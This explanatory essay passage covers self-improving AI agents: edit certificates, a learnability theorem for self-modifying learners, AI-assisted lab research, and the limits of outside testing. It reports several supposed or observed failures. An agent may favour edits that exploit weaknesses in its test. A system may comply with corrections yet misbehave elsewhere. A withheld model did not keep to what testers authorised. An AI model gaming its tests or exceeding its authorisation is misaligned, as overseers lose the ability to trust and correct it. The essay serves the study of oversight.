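The certificate covers the average score. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster can lower the average no more than a complete failure at a routine task can. An edit that helped with most tasks but caused a bridge to collapse once in 10,000 uses could easily pass. Small losses can also add up. If the tolerance were one percentage point, 20 successive edits could lower the score by 20 points even if every certificate were correct.

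The group does not prove that its guarantee holds when the agent proposes its own edits. The agent might come to favour edits that exploit weaknesses in the test. The allowance for changed situations also requires a known limit on ε. The group points out that when a theorem's assumptions fail, the theorem no longer proves its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The system may also reject edits indefinitely, because it is designed to put safety ahead of progress.

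The benchmark results provide no evidence about this test, because the group left it out of the live runs to save time. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* reports that switching on other parts of the architecture raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run.

In a smaller example, testing showed that a plausible fix did not work. Many of the agent's edits to software were failing to apply, apparently because it was copying formatting marks into them. A programmer would probably have installed a routine to remove the marks. The system tested such a routine on 34 failed edits and rejected it because it repaired none of them.

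### When better scores undermine learning

Even if every change improves the score, the changes together may leave an agent less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a theorem about when this can happen. The theorem concerns a learner that searches a family of rules for a good one. The family is learnable if, with enough examples, the learner will very probably find a rule almost as good as the best one in the family, whatever process generates the examples.

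Whether a family of rules is learnable depends on its capacity. For rules that give yes-or-no answers, a standard measure of capacity is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible pattern. Suppose an engineer records whether a type of beam held or broke under each of ten loads. If a single-threshold rule fits all ten results, the engineer has some evidence about the next load, because such rules can fit only a few patterns. Rules based on a polynomial of degree 9 can fit all 1,024 possible patterns, so the engineer learns nothing from a perfect fit alone.

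Now suppose the learner may raise the degree by one whenever it can prove that this increases its utility on the data it has. Each step may improve the fit, but if nothing limits the degree, the learner's capacity can grow until no amount of data is enough.

The theorem applies to the reachable family, which contains every rule the agent could come to consider under its own policy for accepting changes. The agent remains able to learn from every possible source of examples if and only if the capacity of the reachable family is bounded. Wang and colleagues assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source and that errors have a bounded loss, and they analyse one kind of modification at a time.

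Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. Suppose every version of the agent contains only one rule, and so has a capacity of zero, but the agent may move to any other rule. The reachable family then contains all rules and has infinite capacity.

Much like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the agent in the theorem proves that each change is beneficial before making it. But it proves only an immediate gain on limited evidence, whereas the Gödel machine considers the rest of its lifetime. Even a valid proof offers no protection if the agent has chosen the wrong quantity to increase.

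Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by at least a fixed margin and keeps the capacity below a cap that rises with the number of examples. Designers with results for 1,000 loads could therefore allow more complicated rules than designers with results for 50.

The theorem's guarantee covers every possible source of examples, so an agent that breaks the condition may still learn well from the examples it actually meets. The theorem also assumes a fixed source, which is doubtful for an agent whose changes to itself alter the situations it faces. An agent that satisfies the condition may also efficiently learn how to pursue a bad goal.

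*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human oversight. People correct an AI system through a limited number of examples, such as ratings of its answers. If the system's capacity has grown without limit, it may comply with every correction and still behave badly in other cases. This argument rests on the theorem and not on any observed case, but it affects the earlier estimates of how often overseers can repair errors, because correction might become less effective even if the agent never resists it.

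### AI in the laboratories' own research

The companies that train the largest models now use them to help develop the next ones. Anthropic (2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so it depends partly on their judgement.

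OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, says it has built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

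People also decide which results to use. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them an automatic score guides the improvement while people audit the results and control deployment. They found few systems that generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review, but they caution that outsiders know only what laboratories publish about their most advanced work.

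This work goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine because it helps develop new language models as well as the code around a frozen one. A new model may differ from the old one in ways that no list of edits describes, so developers have to test it from scratch.

These tests can lead a company to withhold a model. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, because the model did not reliably keep to what testers had authorised it to do. OpenAI could act on this result without knowing whether the model trusted its own reasoning. But the model had already run inside the company, so withholding it protected the public only from the risks of release.

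### Where outside tests stop

People who test an agent from outside do not need a proof that its reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem does not limit them. If changes are small and easy to test and reverse, such tests can largely replace the agent's own trust in its successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to meeting these conditions.

Rare failures are much harder to exclude. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 trials. For an agent to have a 99% chance of surviving a million independent changes, each change must carry a risk below one in a hundred million. Showing this for a single change with the same confidence would take about 300 million trials without a failure. A new version of the agent would normally need new trials, unless the testers had other reasons to expect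 it to behave like the old one.

Even these figures hold only if the trials resemble the situations the agent will meet. Testing how an agent runs pumps in ordinary weather gives little evidence of how it will run them in a flood. Some behaviour also takes too long to test. Schmidhuber observed that if an agent's success depends on its whole life, fully testing one program would take that whole life and leave no time to try another. He wanted proofs partly to predict the results of tests that nobody could run.

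The testers also have to recognise a good result. Chen and colleagues rank ways of evaluating AI output by reliability, with formal verification at the top and a system's assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that self-improvement works best where the checks are strong, as in mathematics and coding, and call the evaluator the bottleneck in every area they surveyed. A tester can run a program she could not have written to see whether it works, but she cannot check a plan for a national railway this way. If the agent understands railways much better than she does, she may reject its best plan or approve one with a flaw she cannot see.

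The problem is greater when the plan is a design for the next AI system. If the testers cannot follow the design, they may ask the present system to evaluate it. They then depend on that system's ability to judge reasoning more capable than its own, and its scores on tasks with known answers do not directly measure this ability.
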